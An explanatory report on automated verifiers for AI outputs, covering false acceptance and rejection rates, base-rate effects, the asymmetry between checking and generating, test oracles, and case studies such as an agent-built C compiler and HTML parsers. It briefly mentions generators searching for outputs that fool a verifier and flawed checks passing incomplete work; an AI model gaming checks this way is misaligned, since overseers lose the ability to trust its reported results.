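# Automated verifiers for checking AI outputs: construction, cost and reliability

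## What an automated verifier is and how its errors are counted

An automated verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects the output of an AI system. That system is called the *generator*, and the *specification* states what a correct output must satisfy. A verifier can be a single line of arithmetic, a test suite that runs generated code, a proof checker, or a second language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) represents a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject.

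Organisations build verifiers because generators produce more code, text and data than people have time to read. Whether a verifier helps depends on how often it accepts wrong outputs, how often it rejects correct ones, and how many of the outputs were wrong before it ran. Software engineers have asked the same questions about their tests for decades.

### A program that adds up invoices

Suppose a company receives invoices as scanned pages. A language model reads each page and extracts the supplier, the line items and the total. A short program adds up the line items and compares the sum with the total. If the two match, the record goes to the payments system; otherwise, a clerk looks at the page. The language model is the generator and the short program is the verifier.

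The specification requires every extracted field to match the page. Checking the sum is an easy substitute that works because invoices follow fixed arithmetic. Peppol's *IBR-CO-10*, a rule from an international standard for electronic invoices, requires the stated sum of the lines to equal their actual total, and any violation is "fatal". For self-billed invoices, Peppol publishes the rule as one line of test code, which rounds the sum to two decimals before comparing.

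The program can make two kinds of error. If the model misreads the supplier's name but gets every amount right, the amounts still add up to the total and the program accepts a wrong record, which is called a *false acceptance*. A *false rejection* occurs when the program rejects a correct record. This can happen when the model copies the page faithfully but the shop's till rounded oddly, so the printed lines don't add up to the printed total.

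Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, built a fuller version of this system for receipts and invoices. Their checks require each extracted value to appear word for word in the scanned text and the amounts to agree within 0.5%. They also ran the arithmetic checks on reference labels that an annotator had corrected by hand, with no AI extraction involved. These labels failed for 3.5% of receipts in one collection and 4.5% in another. The most common cause was confusion between decimal commas and points. Some receipts showed a discount only as a percentage, which the checks could not handle, and some had faded or cropped figures. On a few, the printed amounts did not add up.

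### Where people use verifiers

The invoice program checks each output before release. Scientific conferences have begun to check bibliographies in a similar way, since language models sometimes invent references. According to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers without review if they contained confirmed fabrications. It also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

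A verifier can also choose among several outputs. In rejection sampling, the generator keeps producing answers to the same problem until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts and kept the last answer if none passed.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward. The verifier scores the generator's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. A wrong verdict can therefore change the generator and its later outputs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists executable checks and learned evaluators as the two sources of these rewards.

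The remaining use is evaluation, in which a benchmark runs a verifier over a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks and reports the share that passed. Companies and researchers draw conclusions from this score, though they don't immediately release or retrain anything. A faulty verifier distorts the score for every model they test.

### Passing the check, meeting the specification, pleasing the user

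When someone reports that an output "passed verification", they may mean that the check returned accept, that the output meets the specification, or that it is what the user wanted. These are different claims. For example, an invoice record can pass a check that its amounts add up but name the wrong supplier. Even a record that matches the invoice in every field may be useless to the company if the invoice duplicates one it paid last week.

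A check departs from its specification when it tests too little or too much. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to decide whether a model has made a requested change to a software project. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passed. Others required implementation details that the task description never mentioned, so they failed working code. Experienced engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, including tasks with faulty descriptions as well as those with faulty tests. An automated pipeline counted 200, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

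Engineers have long used the terms verification and validation to distinguish meeting a specification from meeting the user's needs. The international standard quoted in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* defines verification as confirmation that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation is checking whether those were the right requirements. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* credits the computer scientist Barry Boehm with the usual short form, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

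The distinction matters more when the request is a sentence in English. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, or to remove every number that repeats. Writing the request in a formal language forces a choice between the two, but the specification may still leave out other parts of the intent. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that many programs may satisfy such an incomplete specification. Even a machine-checked proof has this limit. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, the core of the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement.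 It does not check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some had poor style, which the tests did not cover, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems could do with a second try. The maintainers' judgments were also noisy, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR's figure of roughly half already adjusts for this.

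In this report, an output is *correct* if it meets the specification and *wrong* if it does not. When researchers measured a verifier against a different standard, such as a maintainer's opinion, that standard needs to be named because the error rates depend on it.

### The formulas

Take a batch of outputs for which someone has established the truth (doing that with few human labels is a problem of its own). Four quantities describe how the verifier did:

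- False acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- False rejection rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs
- Acceptance precision = correct outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted
- Youden index = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

The two error rates need to be kept separate because they can differ greatly, and a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

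The Youden index combines the two error rates into one number by subtracting both from 1. A perfect verifier scores 1. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, because its false acceptance rate is 1 and its false rejection rate is 0. One that rejects everything or decides by coin toss also scores 0. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier's verdicts are systematically misleading if it scores below 0. Verifiers that reject everything do occur in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs written by language models. In one batch of 222, between 68 and 75 programs, depending on the condition, rejected every test case for their task, and these programs produced more than 93% of the batch's false rejections.

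Acceptance precision is a different sort of quantity, because it depends on the generator as well. If *p* is the share of outputs that are correct before checking, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

acceptance precision = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Lu and colleagues subtract *p* from this to get the *verifier gain*, the improvement from filtering the generator's outputs instead of accepting them all.

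### What counts as a "positive"

The term "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature, because bug-finding tools look for defects and graders look for right answers. In bug-finding it means a reported defect that isn't real, while in grading it means an accepted answer that is wrong.

| Event | Bug-finding tools | Graders | Wording used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong output gets through | false negative | false positive | false acceptance |
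| A correct output gets stopped | false positive | false negative | false rejection |
| "Precision" | share of reported problems that are real | share of accepted outputs that are correct | flag precision; acceptance precision |

Kim and colleagues follow the bug-finding convention, so a false positive in their work is a genuine reference that a checker flagged. Panda (2026) follows the same convention in *FinVerBench*, which asked language models whether company accounts were numerically consistent. Nine of fourteen complete runs had false positive rates of 95 to 100% on clean accounts, which are false rejection rates in this report's terms. Lu and colleagues, Rad and colleagues, and Gupta and Joshi use the grader convention, in which a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

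The denominator of an error rate can also vary. In an appendix, METR uses "false positive rate" for the share of test-passing changes that maintainers would merge, which is an acceptance precision.

For reviewers that report problems one by one, *flag precision* is the share of reported problems that are real, and *flag recall* is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. If each flag rejects one whole output, flag recall equals one minus the false acceptance rate. The Youden index is the same under both conventions, since switching only swaps the names of the two error rates. OWASP, a software-security organisation, uses the Youden index to score bug-finding tools. A tool that reports 98% of real vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 5% of safe cases scores 0.98 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.93.

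### Why the share of wrong outputs matters so much

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 5%, its false acceptance rate is 20%, and its Youden index is 0.75. Now suppose the generator improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, while the verifier's error rates stay the same.

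| | 100 wrong in 1,000 | 10 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 855 | 940.5 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong and rejected | 80 | 8 |
| Correct and rejected | 45 | 49.5 |
| Acceptance precision | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 64% | 14% |

With the weaker generator, the verifier accepts 875 outputs and rejects 125, and a person who checks the rejections finds a real error in nearly two out of three. With the better generator, only about one rejection in seven contains a real error. The verifier is the same in both cases, but the better generator produces more correct outputs, 5% of which the verifier wrongly rejects, and far fewer wrong ones for it to catch. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

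The verifier is 16 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one (80% against 5%). Multiplying the odds that an output is wrong by 16 therefore gives the odds that a rejected output is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the odds rise from 100:900 to 1,600:900, so 64% of rejections are justified. If only 10 are wrong, the odds rise from 10:990 to 160:990, so 14% are justified.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the verifier in the second case. The verifier gives the right verdict on about 95% of outputs, but a program that accepted everything would be right on 99% without catching any incorrect outputs.

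Kim and colleagues' tests of citation checkers show how much flag precision depends on the share of references that are bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the bad references and 5.0% of the good ones. On the benchmark, where a little over half the references are bad, about 92% of its flags were right. If only 2% were bad, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, its flag precision would fall to about 16%, still the highest among the independent checkers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged far more of the bad references (91.6%) but also 16.1% of the good ones. Its Youden index is much higher, 0.76 against 0.43, yet at a 2% rate only about 10% of its flags would be right. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed fabrication does compared with the loss of an hour of a reviewer's time.

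When the generator is poor, the verifier's acceptances become untrustworthy. All four counts can be reconstructed from the percentages that Hemmer and colleagues published for the receipts they processed. Their model, fine-tuned for the task, got every field right on 74 of every 100 receipts. The checks passed 71 of those 74 and 14 of the 26 wrong extractions. The false rejection rate was therefore 4%, close to the 3.5% found with the hand-corrected labels, and the false acceptance rate was 54%. Acceptance precision was still 83.5% because most extractions were right.

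The researchers ran the same checks on extractions from a model without fine-tuning, which got only 2 of 100 receipts entirely right. Both correct extractions passed, as did 42 of the 98 wrong ones. The false acceptance rate was 43%, somewhat lower than before, but acceptance precision was only 4.5%, since just 2 of the 44 extractions that passed were correct.

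## Whether checking is easier than producing

The usual argument for automated verifiers is that many tasks are easier to check than to do, a machine can do the checking, and low-cost checks make even an unreliable generator useful. John Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, writes that if verifying is far easier than generating, "it's OK if an AI solution is unreliable". But low cost alone does not make a check useful. Hemmer and colleagues' receipt checks cost almost nothing to run, yet nearly everything they accepted from the weaker model was wrong.

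### Easy and hard cases

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses *asymmetry of verification* to mean that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. For example, solving a hard Sudoku requires trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, because the obvious way to check is to add the numbers again. An essay can be harder to check than to write, since a factual claim takes a few seconds to type and perhaps an hour to look up. Wei's most extreme example is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which anyone can propose at once but which would take years to test.

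Wei also counts Instagram as easy to check, because any layperson can quickly see whether the site works, even though engineers spent years writing the code. That is true only in a weak sense of "works", such as whether a photo uploads. A visitor can't see whether the site keeps private photos private under every possible request. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, more usefully distinguishes checking whether code passes a specific test, which he considers easy, from checking whether it fulfils a specification, which he considers hard.

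A verifier can be worthwhile even when checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Ordinary software adds 900-digit numbers instantly and without error, so it can check a language model's sum by redoing it, much as the invoice program does. Easier checking matters when there is no fast and reliable way to do the task itself.

### Preparation and the verifier's law

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei gives the example of a competition maths problem, where anyone with the answer key can mark a final answer at a glance. Code is tedious to read, but a good set of test cases checks it quickly. Someone has to prepare the answer key or tests, whether a problem-setter, a programmer or an AI agent that writes verifiers. The effort is easiest to justify when the same check applies to many outputs, as in training or on a benchmark. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. If the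 task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers, but a correct answer may not be on it.

Yegon Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes two kinds of information that can help a verifier. An answer key is "privileged information", which nobody knows how to derive from the problem and the proposed solution alone. A program's execution log is "auxiliary information", which a system can always generate and which saves the verifier some computation. A company that uses a generator on new problems usually has no answer key, so it has to rely on the tests and logs it can produce.

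Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task suitable:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** a verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
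- **Low noise:** the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Graded reward:** the verifier can rank solutions to one problem instead of only passing or failing them.

The reasoning is that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and it learns most when each one is based on fast, informative feedback. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one is a task with all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes and scores candidate solutions, works on problems like this.

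As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This support is weaker than it sounds because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, since, as he also says, benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Low noise is also easy to take for granted. The faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro, for example, were fast and scalable but noisy.

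### What the asymmetry means exactly

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea, and the standard example is a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". The task is to set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true part. Take these three clauses:

- *x* or *y* or not *z*
- not *x* or *y* or *z*
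- not *x* or not *y* or not *z*

Suppose someone proposes *x* = true, *y* = false, *z* = true. The first clause holds because *x* is true, the second because *z* is true, and the third because *y* is false. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the clauses, which for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses means at most 1,200 lookups.

Finding a satisfying assignment may take far longer than checking one. With 100 variables there are 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a 1985 branching algorithm as an example of a better method than trying them all. Its running time grows as 1.618^*n* for *n* variables, which is still about 8 × 10^20 when *n* is 100. These are worst-case figures, and practical solvers finish many large formulas quickly.

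3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size). P is the class of problems that a program can *solve* in polynomial time. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

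Until October 2026, many researchers relied on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow defines it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as the claim that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it that month. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm with no human input. The exponent in the new running times grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, but the running times are still far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open.

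The refutation makes no practical difference to the gap between checking a solution and finding one. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large.

3-SAT also shows a limit of the asymmetry, because one pass through the clauses can't confirm a generator's answer that no assignment works. Cook notes that it is typically harder to certify that a problem has no solution, although some problems allow a "certificate of infeasibility". Similarly, one input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but a proof that it never crashes must cover every input.

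### How the asymmetry appears in language models

A task that is easy to check in theory might still be hard for a language model to check. Lu and colleagues compared the gains from using a verifier across nine sets of problems and found larger gains on 3-SAT, Sudoku and two sets of school-level maths problems. Gains were smaller on questions about common sense or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

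They also write that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut, which may be true of a model working through the entries. A program, however, can use Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both sides of the equation AB = C by a random vector and compares the results. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications, against a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method. A wrong product passes each trial at most half the time, so ten independent trials reduce the chance of accepting it to below one in 1,000.

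Checking a fact can be easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right answer, and the gap usually closed with further training. After the researchers retrained them on sentences with a changed answer, the models began to give the new answer, but when asked to verify, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one. A model like this, used as a verifier, would accept outdated facts that it had stopped producing.

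### Whether a machine can do the check

The premise that checking is easier than producing holds best for code. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes how a model searches for candidate programs and a compiler or test suite checks them without having to find the solution. It concludes that this approach can't work in fields without an independent verifier.

Mathematics has such a verifier in Lean, but only once someone has written the proof in Lean's language. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes a short theorem that relies on the "painfully obviously true" fact that a few simple operations on bit strings take only polynomial time. He had never thought this step worth mentioning, yet formalising it was very complicated. AI is making formalisation easier. Fortnow's post began with a result that OpenAI had released without a Lean proof, but OpenAI posted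 one before he published.

Checking by hand is not always easy either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on one handwritten manuscript as a graduate student. He gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusted their authors and other readers.

### When an unreliable generator becomes usable

Suppose a generator is right 5% of the time. It needs 20 attempts on average to produce a correct answer, which is fine if attempts are cheap. Now add a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1, so only 51% of the accepted answers are correct. To raise this acceptance precision to 98%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 1,000 wrong answers. The third premise therefore requires a very low false acceptance rate as well as a low cost, and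 the worse the generator, the lower that rate has to be.

Proof checkers come close to this standard. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that the company's model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Unlike a calculator, a model with that success rate can still be useful for open problems, because when proofs are machine-checked, failed attempts waste little more than computing time.

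Cunningham offers a simple model of why generation and verification are worth more together. A person has *n* ideas of unknown value and can pay a cost *c* to learn the value of any one of them, stopping at any point. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, his formula gives an expected gain of

σ − σ^(*n*+1) ÷ (*n* + 1), where σ = 1 − √(2*c*)

Going from one idea to ten raises the expected gain from 0.48 to 0.79 when a check costs 0.02, but only from 0.32 to 0.40 when a check costs 0.18. In the model, a check always reveals an idea's true value.

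### The halting-program objection

NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Critics of the slogan "checking is easier than producing" argue that it generalizes from problems chosen because they are easy to check. Their counterexample is the task of writing any program that eventually halts. A generator can do this with one line that prints "hello", but a verifier must be able to decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

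The generator needs only one good output, while the verifier must be right about every output it may be shown. This is even harder if the generator is searching for outputs that fool the verifier. Yegon Kim points out that adding a search turns a verifier into a generator, but there is no universal way to turn a generator into a verifier, because the generator may never produce some of the correct answers.

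The usual reply is to require the generator to supply evidence. It might submit a program together with a proof that the program halts, for example by showing that a counter falls by one on each round of a loop and that the loop ends at zero. The verifier accepts only programs whose proofs it can confirm. This doesn't solve the halting problem, since the verifier will reject some programs that do halt in order to avoid accepting any that don't. But a generator that is given this rule can write programs that pass.

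Evidence helps in the same way with prime numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes is easy, but a verifier given only the product has no practical way to recover them. If the generator also supplies both primes, with the certificates of primality that Cook describes, the verifier can check them quickly.

The trivial halting program also has no practical use. A company needs a program that calculates its payroll correctly as well as halting. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out that generating under constraints is harder than generating freely.

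It is harder to check a claim that nothing is wrong. If a model reports a security hole and shows how to exploit it, a verifier can often confirm the report by running the attack. If the model finds no hole, the verifier has no attack to run. Unless someone proves that the code is safe on all inputs, the verifier's decision to accept the claim depends on how thorough the search was.

### Whether models are better referees than authors

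Cunningham suggests that language models "may be relatively better referees than they are authors". If so, readers could have the work itself checked and rely less on the author's credentials. He expects documents to come with a checklist showing which models have confirmed, for example, that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. He also advises users to ask for both an answer and a way to verify it, which applies the reply to the halting objection.

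A direct test would compare models with people as both authors and referees. Experts could rate papers by models and by people without knowing who wrote which. Models and human referees could then judge a set of papers whose main results other researchers had since tried to replicate. Cunningham would be right if the models ranked higher among the referees than among the authors. The test should also count the computing used in each role, a question OpenAI addressed by testing review at small token budgets.

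The nearest evidence comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Three leading models of the time wrote proofs for olympiad problems, and mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. Each model then judged its own steps. On most problems, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

Beating the author's score shows only that a model did better than accepting every step. A verifier that accepts everything is right about exactly the steps that were correct, so its score equals the author's. Some weaker models barely did better than that on the full set of steps. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better verifiers, which suggests that checking a solution takes some of the skill needed to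 produce one.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that when a model was trained to produce better answers, its ability to judge its own answers did not improve as much. Training a model only to judge answers, however, also improved the answers it produced. One small model trained this way scored 65.6% on a set of maths problems, 6 points more than the same model trained only to answer.

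## Where the standard of correctness comes from

A verifier needs a standard to compare outputs against. The invoice program uses the rules of arithmetic, a coding benchmark uses hidden tests, and a citation checker uses a database of publications. Software testers call such a standard an *oracle* and the difficulty of getting one the *oracle problem*.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, covers 694 publications on test oracles, from 1978, when the term first appeared, to 2012. They describe the missing oracle as a bottleneck. Researchers had worked for nearly forty years on generating test inputs automatically, but an input reveals a fault only if there is a way to tell that the program's response is wrong.

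The survey measures oracles against an imaginary perfect one, the *ground truth*, which gives the right verdict on every test. Nobody has such an oracle except in trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, so its false acceptance rate is zero. It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, so its false rejection rate is zero. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, write that testers usually aim for completeness and rarely achieve soundness, since an oracle may check only some of a program's outputs. Completeness can also fail, as in their example of an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, though that is accurate enough for the application.

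A test can also pass a faulty program. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner gives the example of a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2, which will pass a test that checks only the answer. He treats every oracle as a heuristic, useful but sometimes wrong in its verdict.

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by the source of their information. A *specified* oracle comes from a formal statement of what the program should do. A *derived* oracle comes from other existing sources, such as an older version of the program, its documentation or other runs of it. An *implicit* oracle relies on general knowledge, for instance that programs shouldn't crash. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge the output.

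### One date parser, several checks

Suppose an AI system writes a function that turns text such as "04/03/2026" into a year, a month and a day, for a company that writes the day first. The company could check it automatically in four ways:

- An assertion requires the month to lie between 1 and 12 and the day to exist in that month.
- A comparison runs the company's old date parser on the same text and requires the same result.
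- A relation between two runs requires that adding one to the day in the text moves the result by exactly one day, provided both dates exist.
- A crash test feeds the function random text and requires it to return a date or an error message.

Here is how these checks would handle five possible faults, assuming the old parser has only the last one and the test inputs include text that triggers each one.

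| Fault in the new parser | Assertion | Old parser | Two runs | Crash test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 31 April | catches | catches | misses | misses |
| Reads 04/03/2026 as 3 April | misses | catches | catches | misses |
| Returns every date one day early | misses | catches | misses | misses |
| Crashes on empty text | misses | catches | misses | catches |
| Reads the year "49" as 1949 when the company means 2049 | misses | misses | misses | misses |

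The assertion is a specified oracle, but it states only a small part of the specification. A fuller specification would list every accepted format and its meaning. Barr and colleagues name three obstacles to using full specifications as oracles. A full specification usually doesn't exist. When one does, it can be imprecise, and its terms may be so abstract that testers struggle to match them with the program's actual output.

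The old parser does well in the table because it is nearly right. Testers call checking against an earlier version *regression testing*. It assumes that the earlier behaviour was correct, so if the company decides that two-digit years now mean the 2000s, someone has to override the old parser for inputs with two-digit years.

A company without an old parser could have a second team write one independently and compare the two. The survey calls this a *pseudo-oracle*. Researchers proposed it for programs written to find answers that nobody knows. With three or more versions, a majority vote can suggest which is wrong, though the vote fails if most versions share a mistake.

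Checking a relation between runs is called *metamorphic testing*. The standard example is the exponential function, for which e^*a* × e^−*a* = 1. A tester can run a program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the results multiply to 1, without knowing what either result should be. A faulty program that always returns 1 would pass, just as a parser that is always a day early passes the date check. The method also works when the output isn't a number. For example, a search for pages that match either of two queries should return at least as many pages as a search for one of them alone. The main difficulty is finding good relations, which people mostly do by hand.

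Testers can also infer an oracle from a program's own behaviour. The tool Daikon runs a program on many inputs and keeps every candidate property that no run violated. If none of the test dates came before 2000, it might keep the property that the year is always at least 2000. People are supposed to reject such accidental properties, but in one study that Barr and colleagues cite, they misclassified half of the incorrect properties.

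The crash test requires no knowledge of dates. Testers call it *fuzzing* when the inputs are random, and it is a common way to look for security holes because almost no input should make a program crash. The test doesn't check whether a returned date is right.

Only a person can settle what "49" means, by asking what the company uses the dates for. Such judgments are slow, and the survey describes two ways to save effort: giving people fewer and shorter tests, and making each test easier to understand. In one set of case studies, researchers used a statistical language model to make generated test strings more readable, and people then judged them faster and more accurately.

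### A C compiler with GCC as its oracle

A ready-made oracle can also show what a generator should fix next. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 AI agents at Anthropic write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions in early 2026, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

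Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wanted a nearly perfect verifier because otherwise, he writes, "Claude will solve the wrong problem". While the agents worked through the test suites, each could pick a different failing test. The Linux kernel was harder to divide up, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

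Carlini used GCC, a long-established compiler, as the oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it broke, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the search. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some files failed only in pairs, so he needed a further search to find those pairs.

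This check detects only errors that stop the kernel from working, and it doesn't measure efficiency. The compiler's output ran less efficiently than code from GCC with all optimisations off. The agents also never managed to write a compact enough compiler for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, so the finished program calls GCC for that step.

More seriously, the compiler still mistranslated some programs without any warning. Regehr (2026), whose research group built the random test-program generators Csmith and YARPGen, reports results that someone had posted on the project's page. The new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. A compiler can therefore pass 99% of a fixed test suite and still mistranslate one in seven randomly generated programs.

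*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that checks compilers by *differential testing*, which means running several implementations of one specification on the same input and looking for disagreement. Csmith generates a random C program, several compilers compile it, and each compiled version prints a checksum of its variables. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

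Comparing the outputs of several compilers reveals a bug only if the test program has a single correct meaning. The C standard of the time left 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and let compilers choose among several options in another 52. If a program relies on any of these, compilers can produce different outputs without any of them having a bug. Much of the complexity of Csmith, which generates random test programs, comes from avoiding these cases. Yang and colleagues used it to report more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs, although developers had long relied on fixed test suites.

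Regehr then repaired the AI-written compiler. He ran YARPGen in a loop, shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 YARPGen programs overnight, and none of about 200,000 from Csmith. Most of the bugs were mistakes a programmer makes by not reading the C standard carefully, such as confusing signed and unsigned numbers.

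Those clean runs are good evidence for the parts of C that the two tools generate and weak evidence for the rest. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that when Csmith apparently could find no more bugs in GCC and its rival LLVM, other techniques still found many. The programs each tool tends to generate leave some parts of a compiler untested. Regehr expects the repaired compiler to contain more basic bugs that the tools can't find.

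### HTML parsers with a ready-made test suite

An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of headings, paragraphs and other elements. Many pages contain malformed HTML, but the HTML5 standard specifies the correct tree for those too, so the correct output is much less open to dispute than in C. The html5lib project publishes thousands of test inputs with their correct results.

*How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* (Stenström, 2025) describes building a Python parser against these tests. Stenström's first attempt passed under 1% of them. After a couple of months of spare-time work, including a complete restart, he had a parser of about 3,000 lines that passed them all. The html5lib project's own parser passed 88%. Stenström reviewed the agents' code but says he still doesn't properly understand HTML5 parsing, so his confidence in the result rests largely on the tests.

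Later ports took far less work. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes a port that took eight prompts and about four hours, during which Willison also did other things. The agent wrote 9,000 lines, which would have cost $29.41 without his subscription. Willison reports 9,200 passing tests, but the agent's closing summary adds up to 8,892 passes and 13 skipped tests. The skipped tests all involve scripts. The price was low partly because the agent had Stenström's working parser to translate.

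The suite didn't measure speed. Stenström's first complete version was three times slower than html5lib's parser, which already had a reputation for being slow. In *swift-justhtml*, Willison (2025) relayed benchmarks in which the JavaScript port took 1,035 milliseconds, a Swift port 1,313 and the Python original 4,189.

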